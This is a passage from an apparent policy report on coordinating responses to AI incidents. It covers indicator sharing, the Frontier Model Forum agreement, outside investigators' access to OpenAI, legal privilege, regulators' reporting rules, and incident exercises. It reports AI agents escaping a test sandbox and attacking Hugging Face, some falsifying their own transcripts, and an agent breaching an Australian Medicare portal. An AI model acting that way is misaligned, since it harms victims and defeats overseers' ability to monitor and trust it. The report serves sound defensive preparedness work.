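A method called private set intersection mostly solves this problem. Each company converts an indicator to a number, *h*. One company raises its number to a secret power, *a*, and the other raises its own to a secret power, *b*. They exchange the results, and each company raises the number it received to its own secret power. If both started with the same indicator, they end up with the same number, because (*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*. They use a form of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out the other company's power, so neither can test guesses on its own.

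A dishonest company could still add guesses to its list of indicators before the comparison, so the centre should limit how many indicators a company can submit and record each request.

None of these methods helps if a company hasn't collected its own indicators. On 13 July, Hugging Face could have submitted a complete list of stolen credentials and found no match, because OpenAI hadn't yet checked which credentials its agents held.

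#### Delayed publication

Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Developers could agree on a similar delay for incident reports. This would protect unpatched systems and give lawyers time to remove genuine trade secrets.

The team should warn victims as soon as it knows which credentials or machines are at risk, and leave the explanation for the report. The report should have a fixed publication date, extended only if someone can name the flaw that has not yet been repaired.

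### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Forum members already have agreed terms for exchanging sensitive information. Their March 2025 agreement covers three categories, which the Forum says it kept deliberately narrow:

- **Flaws** that could compromise a model, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including information about attackers and technical indicators.
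- **Capabilities of concern**, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

Members may use what they receive to improve threat detection, develop models more safely, prepare for incidents, evaluate models, strengthen safeguards, do safety research, write internal guidance, improve monitoring and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Each use must serve safety or security.

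These limits address the fear of helping a competitor. When a developer reports a jailbreak, its rivals can train their models to resist it but are not allowed to use the report to make a better product. The limits are harder to apply to a report about a new capability, because knowing that something is possible can change a company's research plans whatever the agreement allows.

The agreement appears to do much less for a live emergency. For incident response, its purpose is to help members strengthen their plans by identifying procedures and countermeasures "in advance". A member could probably send an indicator during an attack, because the threat category includes indicators and recipients may use them to improve detection. But the Forum's description mentions no deadline for replying, no access to another member's logs and no duty to send staff.

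The threat category also focuses on attacks against models, but in July, agents running on OpenAI's models were the attackers. Hugging Face was not a Forum member, so it would have needed a member to pass on its questions.

A short addition to the agreement could fix much of this. It could make live response a permitted use, require each member to name a duty officer who answers within an hour, and let members pass indicators to victims outside the Forum.

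Little is public about the agreement's results. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. Its brief gives no figures and describes no incident that sharing helped prevent or shorten. These omissions are understandable because the agreement depends on confidentiality, but they leave outsiders unable to judge how well it works.

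### What outsiders saw after the July intrusion

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The terms of that access show what a developer will accept when it wants outside help but has secrets to protect.

Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. This was ten days after the alert that led to the discovery, though they don't say when the discussions began. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

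| Visit | Main records available | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more and all 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Time, because the full set of entries arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with staff on hand to explain how OpenAI had chosen them | About 70% of the relevant agent activity |
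| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | Slightly less than 10% of the activity on the message board |

It took the investigators 17 days from the agreement to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the delay. The investigators asked for broader records on 3 August but offered to continue without them, and OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. A contract signed in advance would not have been enough, because OpenAI would also have needed a quick way to find and export every relevant transcript.

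The investigators could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI let them use one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, for free to analyse the transcripts. They estimate that this use was worth about $400,000, and they took no other payment. Between their first and last visits, OpenAI increased the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold. OpenAI's cyber safeguards hindered their work at first, much as other developers' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without those filters.

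#### What OpenAI held back

The investigators could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was sensible containment, but it meant nobody could rerun the model to see how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. A response plan should specify who can reopen a dangerous model for tests, and in what kind of isolated environment.

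OpenAI limited what the investigators could publish. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw model reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, and part of one agent's name.

Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators marked important cuts and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. This practice is worth copying because it shows readers where the gaps are. Despite the cuts, the public learned more about the agents' reasoning than it would have from the company alone. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report has almost no verbatim model reasoning.

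The agreed list of questions excluded more information than the redactions did. The investigators answered seven questions, including which models took part and whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

#### Was the investigation independent?

Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms in comments on the report by Wijk and colleagues. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could remove passages and decide whether to invite the same people back. Another thought the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. A third replied that OpenAI had at least brought the investigators back when the first set of records proved inadequate.

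The investigators partly concede the criticism about future access. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

I think the critics are right about the scope, but the report is still valuable. It describes about 700 agents attacking another company and some agents falsifying their own transcripts, which OpenAI would be unlikely to publish as marketing.

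The same terms would not suit emergency responders. OpenAI took five days to return comments and redactions on the draft of 7 August. That delay is tolerable for a public report, but a responder who finds a victim's stolen password in a transcript has to warn the victim within minutes. The contract should let responders send indicators to the people at risk without the developer's approval.

Much less is known about CrowdStrike's access. It is unclear which records the firm saw, when it started or what it agreed to keep secret.

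### How legal privilege can restrict sharing

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. This is a common arrangement after a security incident, and it can affect who gets to read the experts' findings.

In the US, attorney–client privilege lets a company refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers made to get legal advice. Courts sometimes extend the privilege to an expert whose work helps the lawyers give that advice. The related work-product doctrine protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

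Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. For example, the fact that OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July isn't privileged, even if a lawyer later wrote about it. Logs and agent transcripts are ordinary business records, so a company can't usually make them privileged by sending them to its lawyers.

A company that shares an expert's privileged report with outsiders may lose the privilege, and people suing the company could then demand a copy. Lawyers may therefore restrict who sees the report, or ask the experts to put as little as possible in writing. When a shared team arrives, another firm could already know how the agents got in but be unable to tell anyone without a lawyer's permission.

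Advance preparation can make privilege harder to claim. After a data breach at the US bank Capital One in 2019, customers sued and asked for a report by the security firm Mandiant. Capital One argued that Mandiant had prepared the report for the bank's lawyers, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One had Mandiant on retainer before the breach, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

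A response team that developers pay for in advance and call after every serious incident looks a lot like Mandiant in that case, so its members should assume that a court could read whatever the team writes.

A developer that gives responders access can still protect legal advice by running two separate investigations. The shared team would establish the facts, contain the incident and pass on indicators. A second team, hired by the company's lawyers, would advise on who might sue and what the company might owe. The retailer Target used two tracks after its 2013 data breach, and in 2015 a court let it keep most of the disputed material from the lawyers' track confidential.

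Keeping a factual record that lawyers don't control costs more, and the lawyers may dislike it. But if the only written account of an attack is privileged, the next victim may never see it.

### Embedded evaluators as responders

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Neither company appears to have said whether these evaluators would help in an emergency.

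Embedded evaluators could start work sooner than outside investigators because they would already have signed a confidentiality agreement, passed the company's checks and received an account. In July, the outside investigators didn't reach an agreement with OpenAI until ten days after the alert. An embedded evaluator could have started reading transcripts on the day of the alert.

Shorter visits show that developers will let outsiders study sensitive systems. In March, METR's *Updates* reported that a METR employee had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. In October, METR published similar work at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also spent three weeks. Both projects found new weaknesses. People who have spent weeks trying to get past a company's monitoring would know which alerts an agent might have avoided.

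However, most evaluators study how models behave, so they would be better at reading transcripts than at rebuilding servers. One or two evaluators also couldn't cover every shift for weeks, but they could start the alignment work and brief the shared team when it arrived.

The roles can also conflict, because an evaluator may later have to judge the company's safety measures, including how it handled the incident. Someone who helped make decisions during the incident shouldn't then assess them. A company might also give evaluators less access if it expects them to take charge in an emergency. The simplest solution is to let evaluators advise and investigate during an incident, leave shutdown decisions to the developer, and have different people write the review.

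An evaluator who depends on the developer for income may hesitate to criticise it. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. That could pay for a fair number of embedded staff without fees from the companies they evaluate.

An evaluator inside OpenAI still couldn't tell Anthropic everything they had seen, but they could take a hostname or a hashed credential from the shared team, search OpenAI's records for it and reply within the hour. If every developer had such an evaluator, a victim could ask someone who was allowed to search the records and didn't work for the company under suspicion.

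## Connecting the shared team to regulators and governments

Evaluators and shared responders can work inside a developer only with its permission. If the developer refuses, or if the evidence is on a cloud provider's machines in another country, they can ask for cooperation but can't compel it. Governments often can, and they can also reach victims and foreign officials a private team has never dealt with. But few governments have the staff to investigate an AI incident on their own.

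### What governments can add, and what they lack

US law requires online services to preserve a customer's records for 90 days when an investigating agency asks, which gives the agency time to get a court order. A shared team could only ask the service not to delete its logs.

Courts can also let officials access computers that belong to neither the developer nor a cooperating victim. In 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to remove attackers' back doors from hundreds of email servers whose owners hadn't removed them. If an AI agent left scripts on hundreds of small companies' servers, a private team that deleted them without the owners' consent could break the law.

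Intelligence agencies may know things that developers don't, for example that a foreign state has been targeting a developer's staff or that someone is offering its model weights for sale. They usually can't share this with people who lack a security clearance, so a few members of the shared team should get clearances before an incident occurs.

Governments are also well placed to warn victims. CISA already contacts organisations when it learns that ransomware attackers have broken in but haven't yet locked any files. A hospital may take a call from CISA more seriously than one from an AI company it has never dealt with. To reach victims abroad, governments could use the 24-hour contact points kept by members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, including the US and Australia. However, members use these contact points for criminal investigations, so a developer's report of its own runaway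 agent might not qualify.

The biggest weakness is staffing. The US government's main centre for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its budget in mid-2025 was about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Hiring outside experts during a crisis would be slow, since even the government's faster hiring routes take months.

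Officials may also be hard to reach. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer loses control of a model and worried employees don't know whom in government to contact. It recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and a clear division of responsibilities among agencies. Without these, an engineer could spend the first hour of an incident explaining basic terms, such as model weights, to someone who then has to find the right department.

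Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed what 24 countries had put in place by the end of August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to an incident and recovering from it. The study relied on public information, so it can't show whether these arrangements would work.

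Governments are slow, too. Even the EU Cybersecurity Reserve can take 48 hours to answer a request, and the July agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than 24. The shared team should therefore do the early technical work and call on officials for what only they can do.

### Where incident reports go

California, New York and the EU have written rules that require developers to report serious incidents. The table gives each rule's deadline and what the recipient must do with the report.

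| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Recipient's duty or power to respond | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Must review the report, and may pass it to state bodies or the federal government | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Must review the report, may pass it to other government bodies, and can enforce parts of the Act | Exempt from public records requests |
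| Both state laws, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovering the risk | Whatever that authority's ordinary powers allow | Depends on the authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission can demand information and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Officials must protect trade secrets |
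| EU code of practice | The same | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The same | The same |

The California entries follow Counsel Stack's reproduction of the law. The New York entries follow IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a close restatement of the Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a developer following it complies with the EU AI Act. The code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer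 then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Those reports go to national market surveillance authorities, partly to give them early warning of harmful patterns, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Unlike the other recipients, these authorities have a deadline, because the Act requires them to take appropriate measures within seven days. The EU has postponed its main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so the code matters more for now.

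#### What the recipients do with them

None of the rules in the table requires the recipient to send responders. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services only to review developers' reports. The office doesn't have to reply, examine the model or warn anyone, although an analysis for the California State Assembly said the reporting system was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

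The office may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list leaves out victims, rival developers and foreign governments, whom a shared team would most need to tell. CalMatters (2025) adds that anything the company describes as a trade secret may be redacted from the reports. The public will get an annual summary without names, the first due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

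The EU code is better suited to an emergency. In its initial report, a developer has to state what it is doing about the incident and what it recommends the authorities do, while a full analysis of the cause can wait. The developer could therefore use the report to ask the AI Office to warn hospitals using the affected model. The Commission could also order the developer to withdraw the model, though it has no deadline for deciding.

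#### Incidents that never trigger a report

Developers may not have to report some of the most urgent events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that California counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if harm follows. A developer could discover that someone had copied its most dangerous model and not have to tell the state until the thief used it to hurt someone. The developer might never learn of the harm, because it would happen on machines the developer can't see. The EU code handles this better by requiring developers to report a theft of weights within five days.

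Reporting deadlines also don't speed up detection. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the incident had met every definition, and New York's law had already been in force, reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. By 23 July, the attack was over and OpenAI had already told Hugging Face and the public.

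### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian medical services portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It admitted the breach publicly in October.

Mediafax reported that discovery took 54 days, which implies a discovery date of 11 August. A standing contact in the Australian government would have sped up notification but not discovery, so it could have saved at most the last 30 of the 84 days.

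Thirty days is still a long time for a government not to know that someone has been inside a health portal. In that time, officials could have checked their own logs before any were deleted, replaced passwords and decided whether to warn patients. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to call a named Australian duty officer within a day of finding such a breach, the government would have known by 12 August.

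The dates don't show what OpenAI did during those 30 days. If its staff spent most of them working out what the agent had touched, a phone number alone would have saved little time. The agreement would also need to allow the first call to be incomplete. "Our agent entered your portal on 18 June, and we don't yet know what it took" is enough for a government to start investigating.

In this case, the notification deadlines in the table would have fallen on 14 August for New York, 16 August for the EU code and 26 August for California, all well before 10 September. But none of those rules would have required a report to Australia, and the breach might not have met the states' definitions, which mostly require someone to have been hurt. A developer whose agents can reach computers anywhere needs contacts in many countries. A shared team could keep one directory of contacts for all its members,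 and each government would no longer have to deal with a different arrangement for every developer.

### Four proposals for a government role

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to do more than receive reports.

| Proposal | Lead body | Trigger | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, July 2025 | None; governments, developers and AI safety institutes share the work | Not yet agreed, which RAND treats as a central gap | Shared definitions, escalation protocols, drills and research on containment |
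| Apollo Research, 2025 | A government agency | Any event that weakens the developer's case that its model is safe for national security | Legal access to the model and its documentation |
| Federation of American Scientists | An enlarged CAISI | A severe AI threat to national security | $67–155 million a year, 80–150 technical staff and a secure computing centre |
| Two-layer warning system, July 2026 | In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security, with CAISI as technical adviser | A report of a dangerous capability, loss of control, security breach or hidden flaw | Expert groups with response plans written in advance |

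#### Deciding what counts

The RAND proposal, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across developers' safety frameworks. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A response triggered only by obvious danger could therefore come too late.

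*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets a much lower threshold. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Anything that weakened such a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have to tell the agency immediately and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

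This would catch near misses, which most current rules don't cover. It might also catch too much, since a new jailbreak posted on social media could weaken a claim in several developers' cases on the same day. An agency with CAISI's 2025 budget could not investigate all the resulting notices within hours. Each notice would need a severity level, so that staff could leave most for office hours and respond immediately to only a few.

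The two-layer system ranks reports using a method that Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking rules that make riskier banks hold more capital. In the first layer, a government coordinator sorts reports and passes them to expert groups on cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and model theft. In the second, developers must accept tighter controls on riskier models, such as stronger isolation or independent audits.

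"Effective compute-at-risk", a measure that serves both layers, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It equals *C* × *A* × *R*, where *C* is the effective computing power used to train the model, and *A* and *R* are its autonomy and reach, each scored from 0 to 1. For example, a model with an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.02 in a sealed test would score 0.018*C*. If it got onto the internet and its reach rose to 0.6, it would score 0.54*C*, 30 times as high.

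Such a score can mislead. Before the July agents escaped, anyone scoring OpenAI's test would have given it a very low reach, because the sandbox was supposed to be sealed. Mehta partly anticipates this problem by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models, so that a sandbox never reduces the score to zero.

#### Incidents each proposal leaves out

A shared team would have to answer calls about public models, internal systems, and security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. Ortega's scheme covers only models that a developer has released to the public, although he notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. As written, it would not have covered the July intrusion, which involved internal tests. Mehta covers only internal systems and leaves public ones for later. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*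 (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries but excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

#### Who would do the work

The Federation of American Scientists gives the clearest account of cost. The enlarged centre it proposes would need $155–275 million to set up, and its annual budget would be about 7 to 15 times CAISI's mid-2025 budget. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

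That would speed up decisions inside the White House, but the centre's emergency role is mainly to assess threats and issue warnings. Others would have to stop the agent and clean up the victim's servers. The most useful part of the proposal for responders is its secure computing centre, where specialists could examine a dangerous model with little risk of theft. The computing centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than developers use for training. Its security would have to withstand attacks by foreign states, and it would take so long to build that planning has to start well before an emergency.

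Mehta's expert groups come closest to a response team. They would have plans for isolating networks and revoking access, and their members would include government evaluators, outside experts and rotating staff from the developers. Mehta acknowledges that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, nor CAISI has the authority to require developers to report, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot. A shared team funded by developers could supply many of these groups' members.

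### Incidents that cross borders

An incident needs a decision about which other countries to involve, and quickly. Gomez and colleagues, most of whom belong to Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, propose eight criteria for making it. Officials work through them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military uses?
3. Did a model help someone make weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of it?
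4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, could the same failure happen elsewhere?

The answers determine whether to escalate the incident internationally, alert other countries, or take no international action. A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, without waiting for proof of harm. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

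The fourth question would have been useful in the Irregular incidents, which involved three developers' models. Officials who looked at each break-in separately could have decided that none was serious enough, even though the break-ins together clearly pointed to a common fault. California's law has no provision for combining related incidents.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases and variations of them. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-backed cyber attack, but less well for harms that build up slowly across many users. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no action, which is a concern because the system is meant to catch near misses with such weapons. The researchers were also testing their own framework, so officials should try it on unfamiliar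 cases before relying on it.

#### The channel between the US and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. It also announced regular talks under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

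It is unclear whether that exchange took place. As of December 2026, neither government appears to have explained who answers the channel, which incidents it covers or how soon the other side must reply. Either side could also decline to answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for a US government attack. A quick message identifying the agent, with indicators that Chinese engineers could check, would help them trace the intrusion to its real source sooner. To send that message, US officials would need the indicators within hours, and a shared team could supply them.

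Formal links of this kind are uncommon. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only seven had fairly stable arrangements for notifying other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

#### China's emergency planning

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible source of national emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security risks alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent.

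In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued emergency response guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases that China uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

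Zhang and colleagues consider the system underdeveloped for catastrophes because most of China's AI rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their recommendations focus on prevention. Regulators would require tests for dangerous capabilities and make developers commit in advance to safeguards that apply when a model reaches a set threshold.

The four severity levels could help in a joint response if other countries agreed on how to translate them. Chinese and American officials could then tell from the first message whether an incident was minor or an emergency.

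### Would a regulator in the room delay the call?

A developer that expects a fine may consult its lawyers before asking for help, and New York's law may have this effect. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the office that receives incident reports will also enforce parts of the law. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If officials from that office joined the shared team's calls, engineers might say nothing until they were sure what had happened.

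A purely private team could hide a failure, because developers would pay for the team and might control what it published.

Uber's handling of a data breach supports both objections. In November 2016, hackers told the company they had stolen data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. The company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements, and Uber didn't disclose the breach for about a year. In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation. The investigation gave Uber a motive to hide the new breach, and Uber was able to hide it because it dealt with the hackers privately.

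Fear of a penalty does the most damage in the first hours, when waiting lets an agent spread. Secrecy does more damage over the following days and weeks, as victims wait for warnings and other developers keep running the same flawed software. Officials with the power to punish should therefore stay out of the early response, as long as someone outside the industry immediately gets the facts that victims need.

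Penalties should fall mainly on late or dishonest reporting. A developer that expects the same fine whether it reports an incident after an hour or a month has little reason to hurry. Under the EU code, as Zhang and colleagues note, reporting an incident already isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop the Commission from opening a case based on the report.

### Keeping responders apart from enforcers

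Air safety has a well-tested way to divide these jobs. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it can't fine an airline or write safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to act on the recommendations. The board lets the aircraft's manufacturer take part because its engineers know how the plane works, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. People suing over a crash can't use the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence.

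Ortega models his proposal on both aviation agencies, but he would give a single AI agency the power to investigate incidents and to require developers to change their safety procedures. Combining these powers could get fixes in place sooner, but it would give up a separation that helps aviation investigators get candid answers. California partly separates the work. Its Office of Emergency Services receives reports and its Attorney General sues over violations, but the law doesn't stop the office from sharing reports with the Attorney General.

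Britain has tried something similar for cyber attacks. Under a 2023 agreement, the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps victims, doesn't pass their information to the data protection regulator without first asking for their consent, so a company can ask for help without reporting itself. The regulator also looks more favourably on victims who seek the centre's help, and may reduce their fines.

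A shared AI team could use the same arrangement:

- **A liaison officer** from an agency without enforcement powers, such as CAISI in the US, would join the response from the first call.
- **Urgent facts** would go to the liaison officer within hours. These would include which organisations are at risk, the indicators they should look for and whether the agent is still active.
- **Formal reports** would still come from the developer, by whatever deadline the law sets. The shared team wouldn't write them.
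- **The liaison officer's notes** would stay out of any enforcement case.

The last of these requires a law, because an agency's promise wouldn't bind a prosecutor. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is a partial precedent. While Congress keeps it in force, regulators can't use the threat indicators that companies share under it to take action against those companies' lawful activities.

The protection should cover only what people say during the response. The underlying logs should stay available to investigators, or developers could hide evidence by handing it to the liaison officer. The protection should also end if a company lies to the team or destroys records. If a developer hasn't warned a victim within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, the liaison officer should do it without asking permission. That rule alone would have cut the wait in the Medicare case from 30 days to about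 one.

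## Testing whether the arrangement works

A shared team, a liaison officer and a directory of contacts can all be in place and still fail when an incident happens overnight. Developers can find this out beforehand by staging incidents, but exercises differ a lot in what they test, and only some produce a reliable estimate of response time.

### Types of exercise

A discussion exercise, or tabletop, involves only talking. It costs little and is good at exposing misunderstandings, such as two companies each expecting the other to warn a hospital. It can't measure how long a response would take, because participants can say "we would halt the run" in a few seconds even if the halting tool doesn't work.

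A call-out test checks whether people answer. The organiser pages the duty officer at a random hour, without notice, and asks them to confirm, log in and reach someone authorised to stop a run. The test takes an hour or less, so members can repeat it often.

A live technical drill uses real tools against a harmless imitation of an incident. Organisers might run a scripted program in a copy of a developer's research network, where it scans machines, uses a decoy password and contacts a server that stands in for the victim. A script is safer than a real AI agent because it takes only the steps written into it.

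| Interval | Discussion exercise | Call-out test | Live drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No | No | Yes, if the monitoring staff don't know about it |
| Escalation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution | No | Only how fast other companies answer | Yes, if the organisers plant matching traces at two companies |
| Mobilisation | No | Yes, if responders have to open a real log | Yes |
| Containment | No | No | Yes, on the systems in the drill |
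| Notification | No | Only whether contacts answer | Yes, with someone playing the victim |

A few people at each company need to know about a live drill so that nobody reports the planted program to the police. They also need a code word to announce that a real incident has begun.

The value of an exercise also depends on its scenario. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a method from aviation and other hazardous industries that maps who can give which command to whom, then looks for ways each command could go wrong. In one of its scenarios, a security team notices an agent stealing code but delays the shutdown because research managers want the work finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. Mylius suggests that developers share such scenarios with governments for use in exercises. This one would make a better test than a generic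 cyber attack, because participants would have to decide whether the security team can shut down the agent over the managers' objections.

### AI incident exercises so far

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA plans cyber defence with companies, held the first US government exercise on an AI security incident on 13 June 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 AI experts from companies and from US and foreign governments took part in the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir sent staff. CISA kept the scenario secret, as organisers of tabletop exercises usually do. An official said only that it explored current threats and how government and industry could share information about them.

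A second tabletop exercise, held in San Francisco in September 2024, simulated an incident at a financial services company. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to find opportunities for sharing information, protocols for working with companies, and areas for joint operations. CISA put the lessons into a voluntary playbook, published in January 2025, which covers what companies should tell the agency about an AI security incident and what the agency may do with the information.

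The playbook is the clearest change from either exercise. CISA doesn't appear to have published any response times, and a tabletop exercise about sharing information could not have shown how long a developer needs to halt a run. It is also unclear whether anyone used the playbook during the July 2026 intrusion.

It is also unclear whether several developers have practised together since 2024. Public accounts mostly describe companies preparing on their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports on the industry's planning for a catastrophic AI event. The planners expect a large cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, according to the article's text in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, while Anthropic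 declined to comment.

But the planning Curi describes is mainly about educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. That may be sensible for the companies, but it would not shorten any of the six response intervals.

Outside the companies, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has run a crisis simulation that comes closer to the problem. Its *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario that opens with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and then a hint that the developer may have built artificial general intelligence. The ambiguity is realistic, but this kind of exercise tests judgement, so a team could do well in it even if its members lacked working logins.

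International practice is no further along. The World Internet Conference lists joint exercises and learning from past incidents among the most evident gaps in the countries it assessed.

### What GridEx adds

The electricity sector has a more mature routine. Every two years, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid, runs an exercise called GridEx through its information-sharing centre. Graham, the chief security officer of a power cooperative, explains in *GridEx VIII* that the exercise tests how the industry would respond to and recover from coordinated cyber and physical attacks.

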